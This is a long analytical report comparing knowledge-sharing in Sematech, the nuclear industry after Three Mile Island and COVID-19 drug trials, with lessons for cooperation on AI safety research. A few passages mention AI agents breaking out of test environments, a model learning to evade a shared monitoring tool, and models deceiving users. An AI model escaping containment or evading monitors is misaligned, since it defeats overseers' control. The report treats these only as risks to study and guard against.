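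The comparison included only six of the fourteen members, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their research plans. Irwin and Klenow also wrote to all the members. Of the five that replied, three said Sematech had not changed their total research budget, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

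Companies may have spent less on research because they stopped repeating one another's work, or because they did less research and knew less as a result. Irwin and Klenow think the evidence favours the first explanation. Members' profits rose relative to other companies', as one would expect if they were getting the same knowledge for less money. But the rise was five to seven percentage points of sales, several times the research saving, so something else must have contributed. Productivity would have been a better test, because a company that had cut useful research should eventually fall behind, but the figures varied too much to support a conclusion.

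Even the favourable interpretation raises a problem for AI safety. A chip maker that gets the same knowledge for less money has succeeded and can pass the savings to its shareholders, but an AI developer that saves money through a joint safety programme may spend it on making models more capable. The field would then have removed the duplication without learning any faster. To get more safety research out of such a programme, members would have to agree to maintain their own safety budgets, but Sematech had no rule about what members spent outside it.

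### What members kept to themselves

Sematech's members cooperated on production technology but kept product design and most of their research in-house. Sematech itself did not design chips, and its by-laws prohibited it from selling them. This division made commercial sense because better ways to test a machine helped all the members compete with Japan, while sharing a design would have helped a member's closest competitors. AI developers might similarly share monitoring tools and evaluation procedures while keeping model weights and training methods private.

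At first, members also kept new equipment and knowledge from outsiders. An equipment maker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and the consortium licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. These rules discouraged companies from staying out and benefiting for free. Equipment makers disliked losing customers, non-members complained, and Sematech dropped both rules within a few years. It still let members order new equipment six to nine months before everyone else.

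In a government survey that Irwin and Klenow cite, several executives said that technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction" and that sending staff to Austin had been useful. This supports the dual appointments that Ho and colleagues propose for a joint AI safety project. But smaller groups might be left out. Smaller chip companies said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Irwin and Klenow point out that even if these companies had joined, they might have had little say over the research.

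Over time Sematech relied more on suppliers. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, which reviews Sematech as a model for other industries, credits it with common standards for connecting equipment, more reliable machines and better communication between chip makers and their suppliers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, objecting that an organisation founded to develop better processes was now giving money to equipment companies. But a supplier can pass on an improvement to all its customers, including small companies that could never have sent staff to Sematech in Austin.

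### Where AI developers stand

Chip makers had more ways than pizza stores to learn from people they didn't work for, which explains the contrast better than competition or distance does. Engineers had skills that any rival would pay for, equipment makers visited many plants, and a small improvement in yield was worth enough money to justify looking hard for it. A pizza store that cut its costs by a few cents had little that another owner would search for. Chip makers learned from each other even though they competed in a single world market, and they were on three continents, while the pizza stores were close together. Part of the contrast may also come from the data, since a year and a half of records from 36 stores could easily be too little to detect a small spillover that would show up in nineteen years of chip shipments.

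AI developers have most of the chip makers' advantages. Their researchers change employers, as Anthropic's founders did, and many use the same open-source software and buy computing hardware from the same few makers. When someone fixes a bug in a widely used evaluation tool, every team that updates the tool gets the fix, much as chip makers got a better etching machine. An outside organisation that tests models for several developers can also spread lessons, as a supplier does, because it sees how a method fails at one developer before using it at the next. But if its contracts include a confidentiality clause that covers test methods as well as model secrets, it can't use one developer's lesson to help another.

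In their daily work, though, safety teams at rival developers look more like pizza stores with different owners. A researcher whose test keeps crashing can ask a colleague, who may have solved the same problem last month. Someone at another company may have solved it too, but the researcher can't find that out unless the two know each other. Even then, the researcher may not be free to describe the model that caused the problem.

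## Nuclear power: many utilities, one fleet, and a warning that did not travel

Makers of ships, pizzas and memory chips could soon tell from the cost of each unit whether they were improving. Nuclear plant operators get much less feedback about safety because serious accidents are rare. They have to learn mainly from small faults that did no harm, and most of those happen at other companies' plants. Between 1977 and 1979, the American nuclear industry failed to pass on one such lesson.

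In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Operators had no direct gauge of how much water the reactor held, so they went by the level in the pressurizer. When that tank leaks at the top, pressure falls, water in the reactor starts to boil, and the steam pushes other water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then shows a full system while the reactor is losing water. The Davis-Besse operators saw the level rise and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling the reactor.

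The operators avoided serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and had little heat to get rid of. After about 20 minutes, they closed a second valve behind the faulty one.

### Three people who saw it coming

Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor, had sold the same type to several other utilities. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, set up in 1979, found that both the manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had investigated the Davis-Besse incident. Neither told the other utilities what the operators there should have done.

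At least three people understood the danger. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the reactor core, and he wanted clearer instructions for operators. A colleague in the department that advised customers feared the new instructions might cause a different problem. He asked a third department for its view and waited months for an answer. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned utility, independently worked out why the level could rise while pressure fell. He sent his analysis to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, and none of them alerted the utilities.

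By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The company had not told its customers about these failures or stressed them in its training courses.

On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. A control room light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for over two hours, and part of the core melted. According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open if the operators had left the pumps alone. The Commission put the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or more if the owner could not repair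 the reactor.

The lesson from Davis-Besse, in Ohio, reached the manufacturer and the regulator, both of which dealt with every plant of this type, but it went no further. Within Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, the warning got lost between departments. An operator at Three Mile Island had also complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had done nothing. Different utilities ran the two plants, but merging all the utilities would not have fixed these failures unless the merged company had given somebody the job of sorting through incidents and making sure that operators heard about the important ones.

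Publication did not help much either. A large government study of reactor accidents in the mid-1970s had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could end just as badly. By the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated. The study was public, but the NRC did not use it systematically when reviewing designs.

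### What the utilities built

Within a year of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to find weak plants and help them improve. By the end of 1980, every American utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction had joined (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996, *Learning by Accident?*). By 1985, INPO had more than 400 employees and spent $44 million a year.

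INPO took on the job nobody had done in 1977. Plants report their faults to INPO, whose engineers pick out the few that matter elsewhere and send every member an account of what happened, with recommended changes. INPO also sends teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant and check, among other things, whether it has acted on earlier reports. The loaned staff see how another plant does the work, so the inspections also spread know-how that isn't written down.

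INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows the utilities' chief executives how they compare with one another, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive among colleagues. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants, also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a utility with a poor grade pays more.

The utilities had good reasons to accept all this. Most were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another utility. They also shared the consequences of an accident. A second accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country, and federal law required all reactor owners to contribute to compensation for an accident at any reactor. AI developers also share some of the consequences of an accident, but they compete for customers. When their agents broke out of test environments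 in 2026, any developer that reported details also informed its competitors.

Secrecy encourages utilities to be frank, but it also protects poor managers. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had already complained repeatedly to the plant's owner, without much effect. After the closure, INPO took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left. INPO's advice carried much more weight because the NRC could close plants.

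The two organisations also changed how the industry trained its staff. According to David and colleagues, the number of training staff rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989. The utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by only two thirds. Operators can practise with a stuck valve many times on a simulator, which they could not do in a real plant.

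### Fewer sudden shutdowns

When something goes wrong in a reactor, the safety system usually pushes in the control rods within seconds, which engineers call a scram. A scram prevents worse trouble, but at high power it also strains the equipment, and each one is another occasion when a safety system could fail. More than 70 per cent of unplanned shutdowns began with a scram, so the number of unplanned shutdowns is a fair but incomplete sign of how safely a plant runs.

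David and colleagues used records of 5,349 operating periods at 47 American plants, each of which was running before 1976. Their counts imply the yearly rates in the table.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run before any shutdown | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Unplanned shutdowns per plant per year | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Unplanned shutdowns per year of actual running | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
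| Shutdowns from operator error per plant per year | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The second row exaggerates the early improvement because the plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a reactor that is switched off can't shut down unexpectedly. On the same counts, they ran about three quarters of the time in the first period and two thirds of the time afterwards. The third row corrects for this difference, but it doesn't account for plants being more likely to fail in the first days after a restart, or after a long stop for heavy repairs.

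For the last row, the three researchers estimated the chance that a running plant would have an unplanned shutdown on a given day:

risk on day t = baseline(t) · exp(plant effect in that period + effect of recent maintenance)

The baseline is how risk changes as a run gets longer, and it is the same for all the plants. Each plant also has a separate effect for each of the three periods, so comparing its effects before and after the accident shows how its risk changed. The average risk fell by 20 per cent at first and by nearly half in the end, with a margin of error of about five percentage points on the second figure.

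Shutdowns caused by operator error fell by nearly 80 per cent per plant, while those caused by equipment failure fell by about 65 per cent. The reforms concentrated on training, so if they worked, one would expect the larger fall to be in operator-error shutdowns. Shutdowns with no identified cause became slightly more frequent, but not by enough to explain the difference.

### How much of this was the accident?

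Plants tend to run better as they age and their staff get to know them, so some improvement would have come without an accident. David and colleagues argue that ordinary experience cannot explain the timing. The improvement sped up, whereas on a learning curve it would have slowed down. The plants' average risk fell by about 4 per cent a year and then, when most of them were in their second decade, by about 7 per cent a year, measured from the middle of each period to the middle of the next.

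By a rough calculation, ordinary experience accounts for a little over three fifths of the improvement and something else for the rest. The median plant in the sample opened in 1973, so it was about five years old by the middle of the first period, ten by the middle of the second and sixteen by the middle of the third. If the early 20 per cent fall in risk came purely from doubling the plant's experience, the same learning curve would have cut the risk to about 0.69 of its original level by the third period. It actually fell to 0.51. The calculation probably overstates the role of experience, because the reforms must have contributed to the early fall as well.

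The plants with the worst records improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 had a statistically significant fall in risk, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. David and colleagues think INPO and the NRC contributed to this, since both probably spent most of their effort on the worst plants, which could copy methods that already worked elsewhere. But they measured improvement in absolute terms, and a plant that already has few shutdowns has few left to avoid. By their estimates for each plant, the riskiest group cut its risk by nearly 60 per cent on average and the safest by about 40 per cent, so the worst plants did catch up somewhat.

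Some of that catching up may be luck, since a plant that has a few unusually bad years will probably do better afterward. The researchers think luck is unlikely to explain much of it, because luck should also have made the best plants look worse later, but most of them improved.

Nobody can separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's, because all American plants joined INPO and came under the new NRC rules at about the same time, leaving none for comparison. From 1984 the NRC also required plants to report every event that set off a safety system, and it kept several poorly run plants closed for years. Utilities also had money at stake. The 27 plants whose risk fell significantly lost 125 fewer days a year in total to unplanned shutdowns, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. AI developers don't usually get such a prompt reward for finding a fault in a model,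 and may have to delay a launch because of it.

A good record on frequent small problems also did not rule out a rare large one. Before the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned shutdown of all 47 plants. The two units stood side by side and had the same owner and the same flaw in their cooling systems. An AI model could similarly pass its routine tests for months and still have a flaw that causes a rare, serious failure.

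### One owner, or many

American plants with the same kind of reactor could perform very differently. Brunswick 2 in North Carolina and Cooper Station in Nebraska were General Electric reactors of similar size and age, but before the accident Brunswick 2 was about four times as likely to have an unplanned shutdown. Reactors with the same site and owner were much more alike. In ten of eleven such sets, David and colleagues found no significant difference in risk or in how it changed. The exception was Millstone in Connecticut, whose two reactors came from different manufacturers and opened more than two years apart.

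This resembles the pattern in the pizza stores, but it is weaker evidence of learning. Reactors at the same site usually have the same design, climate and managers, so they could perform alike even if their staff learned nothing from each other. Even after ten years of INPO, the worst plant in the sample was about nine times as likely as the best to have an unplanned shutdown.

France's state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), owned and ran all the country's commercial reactors, built them to a few standard designs and usually put two to six on a site. American utilities bought reactors from four manufacturers and hired different engineering firms to design the rest of the plant, so even two identical reactors could sit in quite different plants.

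In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, Lester and McCabe (1993) compared how French and American reactors performed as their operators gained experience. They concluded that the structure of the American industry had substantially reduced its reactors' performance, for two reasons. The country had adopted several types of reactor, so experience with one was less useful for another. Many separate utilities had also each built their own plant, so few sites had several reactors whose staff could learn from one another. French plants had benefited from both a standard design and shared sites.

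These two causes would call for different remedies. If all the American utilities had merged in 1980, the new company would still have owned four makes of reactor on scattered sites. Separate utilities could have agreed on one design without merging. France had one employer and a few standard designs, which gave it a high spillover share θ. The two countries also differ in other ways, such as their regulators and how they pay for electricity, so the result supports the value of shared experience but does not give a reliable estimate of its size.

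The ranking did not last. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, finds that American nuclear plants have become substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies. He cites evidence that part of the improvement came after utilities sold plants to independent companies that had to compete in wholesale electricity markets, which gave the new owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. But the sales also put more plants under the same owners, and by about 2010 three companies controlled over a third of American nuclear capacity. Competition and fleet size therefore grew together, and both could have helped. At the least, an industry with many owners, good incentives and an organisation like INPO can do very well without a single operator.

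### Building the same reactor again

Construction is a harder test of shared know-how than operation, because a builder may finish a reactor only every few years. French and American construction records show that experience with a design lowered the cost of later reactors of that design, but only when the same engineering firm built them. A different firm using the same drawings gained no measurable benefit, so unwritten know-how evidently mattered a great deal. Similarly, later experience at one wartime shipyard did little for another.

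Keeping to a few designs also lowered costs indirectly. When the reactors under construction at any one time were similar in type, builders finished them sooner, and shorter projects cost less.

Yet construction costs rose even in France, where conditions for learning were nearly ideal. EDF built 58 reactors of one general type between the early 1970s and 2000, starting from proven American designs under licence, with stable regulation and little effective opposition. Operating costs stayed steady, but the real cost of building each unit of capacity went up. Early estimates put the last reactors at more than three times the cost of the first. Official accounts published in 2012 suggested that the cost roughly doubled, whereas a learning curve would predict a fall.

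The main reason is probably that EDF kept changing its reactors. It moved from 900 megawatts to 1,300 and then to about 1,450, and each step brought new parts and replaced more of the original American design with French engineering. Each new design made some of the old experience obsolete, much as a new generation of memory chips did. A single coordinated effort can let everyone learn from the same work, but if it changes that work, everyone can lose some of the benefit of their experience at once.

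### When every plant has the same fault

In late 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection at Civaux in western France, EDF found cracks near welds in pipes connected to the reactor's main cooling circuit. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks in hot water. The pipes belonged to the system that injects emergency water into the reactor, the same kind of system that operators had throttled at Three Mile Island. EDF shut down all four reactors of Civaux's design because they had the same pipes. It then found cracks in a reactor of the previous design, and by May 2022 twelve of its 56 reactors were out of service for corrosion-related checks or repairs.

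French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, partly because maintenance postponed during the COVID-19 pandemic came due at the same time. France imported more electricity than it exported that year, for the first time in over four decades. In a country with a dozen unrelated designs, a single fault would have been very unlikely to shut down so many reactors.

EDF's 32 oldest reactors, whose pipes kept closer to the original American layout, turned out to be much less prone to cracking. French engineers had changed the layout in the later designs, which had apparently put more strain on the welds. Because EDF had kept the older type running, it could still supply electricity and could compare the two layouts, which helped it find the cause.

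Uniformity also made the lesson easy to pass on. Once EDF had found cracks at Civaux, it knew which welds to examine elsewhere, and it could order the inspections without persuading another company. In 1977, the American utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors shared a design and its weaknesses, but nobody made sure they were all told what had been learned about those weaknesses at Davis-Besse. AI developers could easily end up in the same position. If they all adopt the same monitoring tool, a model that learns to evade it at one company may be able to do so at the others, and those companies will need to hear about it within days.

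## COVID-19 drug trials: one large trial and hundreds of small ones

Shipyards, chip makers and nuclear plants learned by repeating much the same job. AI safety researchers often have to find out whether a method works at all, which is closer to the search for COVID-19 treatments in 2020. Doctors in many countries wanted the same answers about the same new disease, and most of them looked for those answers separately.

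A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive a treatment or go without it, so if the treated patients do better, the treatment is the likely reason. A small trial often cannot show whether a treatment works, because luck alone can make the death rates in two small groups differ by several percentage points, and most useful drugs lower the death rate by no more than that.

Doctors learned very little from treating patients without random assignment. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that in the first half of 2020 many guidelines advised against steroids for COVID-19, yet some hospitals gave them to as many as half their patients. By June doctors had treated many people with steroids but still didn't know whether the drugs reduced or increased deaths, because the patients who got them differed from those who didn't.

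### How many patients are enough

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, which covers trials registered by 3 April 2020, calculates how many patients a trial needs to reach that power if a drug prevents a quarter of deaths. The median planned group size in the randomised trials was 134 patients. The last column of the table gives the power of a trial with two groups of 134, calculated for this report from the standard formula.

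| Death rate without the drug | Patients needed in each group for 80% power | Power with 134 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,005 | 11% |
| 20% | 906 | 19% |
| 30% | 540 | 29% |
| 40% | 356 | 40% |
| 50% | 247 | 54% |

About 26 per cent of COVID-19 patients in British hospitals died in the first half of 2020. At that rate, a trial of typical size had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a drug that prevented a quarter of deaths. Otherwise the result would be "no significant difference", which doctors can easily take to mean that the drug doesn't work. A trial that did detect the benefit would exaggerate it by half or more, because the drug would lower the death rate by only 6.5 percentage points, and with so few patients the difference has to reach about 10 points to count as significant.

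Janet Woodcock, who directed work on treatments for the American government's COVID-19 programme, reported that only 5 per cent of more than 400 trials around the world were randomised and had adequate statistical power, according to PharmTech (2021). She complained of waste and duplication. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* assessed the design, feasibility and redundancy of early trials on the main American register, and found that 30 per cent met its standard. The two counts used different tests on different sets of trials, but by either count most trials had little chance of producing a conclusive result.

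The arithmetic resembles a learning curve with a fixed learning rate. A trial's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so each doubling cuts it by 29 per cent. If four groups divide the patients equally and share nothing, each group's margin of error is twice as wide as that of one trial with all the patients. But if the groups study the same question and measure the same outcome, somebody can combine their results later and recover nearly all the precision. The spillover share θ is then close to 1, far higher than anyone measured in shipyards or chip factories.

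### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, a British trial coordinated by the University of Oxford, recruited patients at 176 National Health Service (NHS) organisations. About a tenth of people in British hospitals with COVID-19 took part. The trial required very little work from busy staff. A doctor entered a patient's details on a website, which assigned a treatment at random. Someone at the hospital filled in one online form when the patient went home, died or reached day 28. The organisers got most of the other information they needed from existing NHS records.

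RECOVERY tested several existing drugs at once, including dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation; hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug; lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment; and the antibiotic azithromycin. The organisers could compare every drug with one shared group of patients on usual care. Four separate trials, each with 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care, would need 24,000 people, while four drugs sharing one usual-care group need 12,000. In practice the saving was somewhat smaller, because some patients could not safely take every drug.

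When the trial began, nobody knew how many patients it would need. Its steering committee, which had not seen the results, later set the target at no fewer than 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care. With those numbers, the trial had at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20 to 16 per cent, using a stricter significance threshold than usual. The table gives the final results, with deaths counted over 28 days.

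| Breathing support when the patient joined | Patients | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 1,007 | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 3,883 | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 1,535 | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 6,425 | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight ventilated patients who received it. Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. A trial of a few hundred people could not have shown that the drug's effect differed between these groups, so doctors would have had to guess who should get it.

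RECOVERY assigned its first patients on 19 March 2020 and announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days later. British hospitals adopted the treatment the same day. The 176 organisations had contributed an average of 37 patients each to this comparison, about 12 of them on dexamethasone, which was too few for any hospital to learn from alone. The hospitals did not have to merge to get the answer. They kept their own managers, and their doctors went on deciding how to care for patients. The hospitals only had to agree on a short protocol, accept the treatment assigned by computer and send in their forms.

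### The same drug, 146 times

Hydroxychloroquine attracted early attention because it had worked against the virus in laboratory tests and doctors knew how to use it. Researchers worldwide started almost 700 COVID-19 trials in the first three months of 2020, and one in five involved hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine. Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021) found 146 randomised trials of the two drugs as treatments in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. They contacted the teams behind 83 that looked suitable for a pooled analysis and obtained death counts from 28, half of them unpublished.

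Of these, 26 tested hydroxychloroquine, on a total of 10,012 patients. The median trial had 95 patients. RECOVERY supplied 47 per cent of the total and SOLIDARITY, an international trial run by the World Health Organization (WHO), supplied 19 per cent, so the other 24 trials together supplied about a third. In twelve trials nobody died in either group, so those trials could not help show whether the drug saved lives. One Danish trial had planned for 1,500 patients across all its treatments but contributed only two. After the large trials reported that the drug didn't help, the small ones struggled to recruit more patients.

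The pooled odds ratio, which compares the odds of dying with and without the drug, was 1.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.20. A figure above 1 means more deaths with the drug, so hydroxychloroquine seems to have done slight harm. The two big trials gave unusually high doses. In the trials with lower doses, which were nearly all the others, the odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.30. Even pooled, those trials could not rule out either a cut of a quarter in the odds of death or a rise of nearly a third.

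Some repetition was sensible, because the first trial of a promising drug may be wrong. But the hundredth trial of hydroxychloroquine seems to have had little purpose. Its patients could have helped test another drug, and its doctors would have learned more by enrolling them in a trial that was likely to finish. The duplication probably came from many reasonable decisions. A hospital with an eager research team, a cheap drug and no large trial to join could start its own study, and nobody was responsible for suggesting an alternative.

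Small trials can also go unpublished. The odds ratio was 1.12 across the published hydroxychloroquine trials and 0.92 across the unpublished ones, although the difference could well be chance. Axfors and colleagues note that researchers tend to be slow to publish results showing no effect, especially from small trials. RECOVERY also published its positive result on dexamethasone faster than its negative result on hydroxychloroquine.

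### Combining the steroid trials

After RECOVERY's announcement, doctors in other steroid trials could hardly go on withholding steroids from very sick patients, so several trials stopped before they had recruited enough people. One of them, the Brazilian trial CoDEX, had 299 patients. Over four weeks, those on dexamethasone averaged 6.6 days alive and off a ventilator, compared with 4.0 for those not assigned to it, but *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* reports no significant difference in deaths.

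A WHO-sponsored analysis combined data from seven steroid trials, including RECOVERY's critically ill patients. Of the 678 patients given a steroid, 222 (33 per cent) died, compared with 425 of the 1,025 (41 per cent) who were not given one. The odds ratio for death was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that the six trials other than RECOVERY had individually found no difference in deaths. Counting how many trials found a benefit would therefore have suggested that steroids had failed in six of the seven.

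Sterne, Diaz and colleagues (2020), in *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19*, set out what the trial teams had to agree on:

- The analysis would cover critically ill patients in hospital whom a trial had assigned at random to a steroid or to usual care or a placebo.
- The main outcome would be death from any cause within 28 days.
- Each team would supply the number of patients who had died and survived in each treatment group, in total and for the same list of subgroups.
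- A dose would count as high if it was stronger than 400 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day.
- Every team would describe its methods on the same form, so that the analysts could look for sources of bias.

Combining the trials' results was much easier when the outcome was death, because it means the same thing everywhere, every hospital records it, and a doctor's opinion of the drug can't change it. One trial had counted deaths at 21 days and another at 30, which was close enough. Serious side effects were harder to compare because each trial defined them differently. Trials that had measured only recovery, each on its own scale, could not have contributed to the main result. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* reports that researchers published standard sets of outcomes for COVID-19 trials only after the first wave, when many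 trials had already fixed what they would measure.

Even when trials measure the same outcome, an analyst can't simply add up their patients. Across the hydroxychloroquine trials, 14.0 per cent of treated patients died, compared with 16.9 per cent of untreated patients, which makes a slightly harmful drug look useful. This happens because RECOVERY's patients were very sick and twice as many of them were on usual care as on the drug, so the trial supplied 55 per cent of the untreated patients in the pool but only 36 per cent of the treated ones. The correct method is to compare treated and untreated patients within each trial, then average those comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This requires separate figures from every trial, and the teams running the trials must be willing to share them.

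NIHR Bristol BRC's *Analysis of seven trials finds that corticosteroids reduce risk of death* describes how the steroid trial teams shared their results before publication, both with one another and with the people writing treatment guidelines. This allowed the trial reports, the pooled analysis and the WHO's guidelines to all come out on 2 September 2020. Academic researchers often guard unpublished results because they want the credit for them, but here the journals cooperated and the teams still published their own papers.

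Pooling the trials solved only part of the problem. RECOVERY provided 59 per cent of the patients, and without it the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.07, as *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?* reports. The smaller trials pointed the same way but could not have settled the question by themselves. Analysts can only pool data from patients who were already recruited and randomly assigned, so later cooperation could not have made up for the missing comparison groups in other trials.

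### What RECOVERY could have missed

A central trial only helps if its organisers pick drugs worth testing. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* lists the drugs in one of RECOVERY's first protocols as lopinavir–ritonavir, interferon beta, low-dose steroids and hydroxychloroquine. The organisers soon replaced interferon beta with azithromycin. Of the resulting four drugs, only the steroid reduced deaths. The organisers could easily have defended leaving steroids out, given the guidelines of the time. The largest trial in the country would then have spent the spring showing that three drugs didn't work. That would still have been useful, because doctors would have stopped prescribing them, but many more people would have died.

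The organisers also choose the dose. Two thirds of the pooled evidence on hydroxychloroquine comes from RECOVERY and SOLIDARITY, which both used high doses. The other trials have a wide margin of error, so people can still argue that a lower dose works. Axfors and colleagues found no sign that the dose mattered, but with so few patients on lower doses, they could have missed a modest difference.

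Independent trials filled some of these gaps. The pooled steroid analysis included patients from 12 countries, some of whom had received hydrocortisone, which gave a result similar to dexamethasone's. This made it more likely that steroids in general were helping and that the finding did not depend on something particular to British hospitals. Smaller trials could also take measurements that RECOVERY had left out to keep its forms short, such as laboratory tests that might explain why a drug works.

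REMAP-CAP, a separate international trial in intensive care units, found that two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab, also reduced deaths. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Treatments for COVID-19* reports that the NHS changed its guidance in January 2021 because of that trial. RECOVERY, which was also testing tocilizumab, confirmed the benefit a month later. Like RECOVERY, REMAP-CAP was a large trial that tested several treatments under one protocol at many sites. The pandemic therefore supports having two or three large trials with different organisers much more strongly than it supports having 146.

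A large trial's result can also stop the other trials that would have checked it. After RECOVERY reported, the other steroid trials stopped for ethical reasons, though they could have tested whether its result was right. When an error would do serious harm, it helps to have a second trial well under way before the first one reports.

Pooling trials offers some protection against bad ones. In a 2024 *Author Correction*, Axfors and colleagues reported that a journal had retracted one of the hydroxychloroquine trials. When they removed its 194 patients, the pooled odds ratio stayed at 1.11. The same kind of error in RECOVERY would have changed the answer.

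### Patients and AI models

Safety researchers face the same problem of small samples when they look for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs of a test. A group that runs the test 500 times has a 39 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. Six such groups together have a 95 per cent chance, provided they follow a common procedure and test the same version of the model. If each group uses its own prompts and its own definition of "dangerous", five may report no dangerous behaviour, and nobody can work out what the six results mean together.

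Safety groups can usually get a larger sample more easily than doctors can. Patients are scarce, and a person in one trial often can't join another, but a safety group with enough computing power can run the missing 2,500 tests itself. That is harder when each run is a long, expensive task or when the experiment needs human volunteers. For most other tests, samples are small more because of limited budgets than because the field is divided.

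Agreeing on what to count is harder in safety research than it was for the steroid trials, where doctors could agree on whether a patient had died. Two researchers reading the same transcript may disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its user, and their disagreement can matter more than any difference between models. Safety groups also have less time to combine their results, because a new model can make findings about the last one obsolete.

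The hospitals, like the nuclear utilities, lost no customers by cooperating, whereas AI developers might. Medical researchers also record trials in public registers before they start, and AI developers have no equivalent. Axfors and colleagues used those registers to find 146 trials, including some that had stopped early or whose results were never published. Without a register, nobody can make a similar count of safety evaluations that failed or that a group abandoned halfway.

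RECOVERY also tested drugs that other people had already invented, including dexamethasone, which was more than sixty years old. Safety researchers can likewise use a common protocol to compare existing methods, such as two ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. When no known method works, they have to search for a new one, and it becomes more useful for groups to try different things.

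## Experiments on how much researchers should share

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing development projects the US Air Force should fund at once. He found that the case for funding several was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

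Suppose a problem has four possible approaches, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. All four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so a field that tries all four has a 76 per cent chance of at least one success. If four groups all try the same approach, and whether it works doesn't depend on who tries it, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

Each extra approach adds less to the chance of success than the one before. With one, two, three and four approaches, the chance is 30, 51, 66 and 76 per cent. The fourth therefore adds ten points, and is worth trying if a success is worth about ten times what the attempt costs. If each approach had an 80 per cent chance, the fourth would add less than one point. An organisation that can wait could instead try the approaches one at a time and stop at the first success. It would run 2.5 projects on average instead of four, but might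 wait four times as long.

Cheap prototypes strengthen the case for parallel work because they let an organisation drop bad designs early. Suppose an approach costs $10 million to develop fully, and the first $1 million is enough to show whether it will work. Committing to a single approach from the start costs $10 million and gives a 30 per cent chance of success. Building all four prototypes and finishing one that works costs at most $13 million and raises the chance to 76 per cent.

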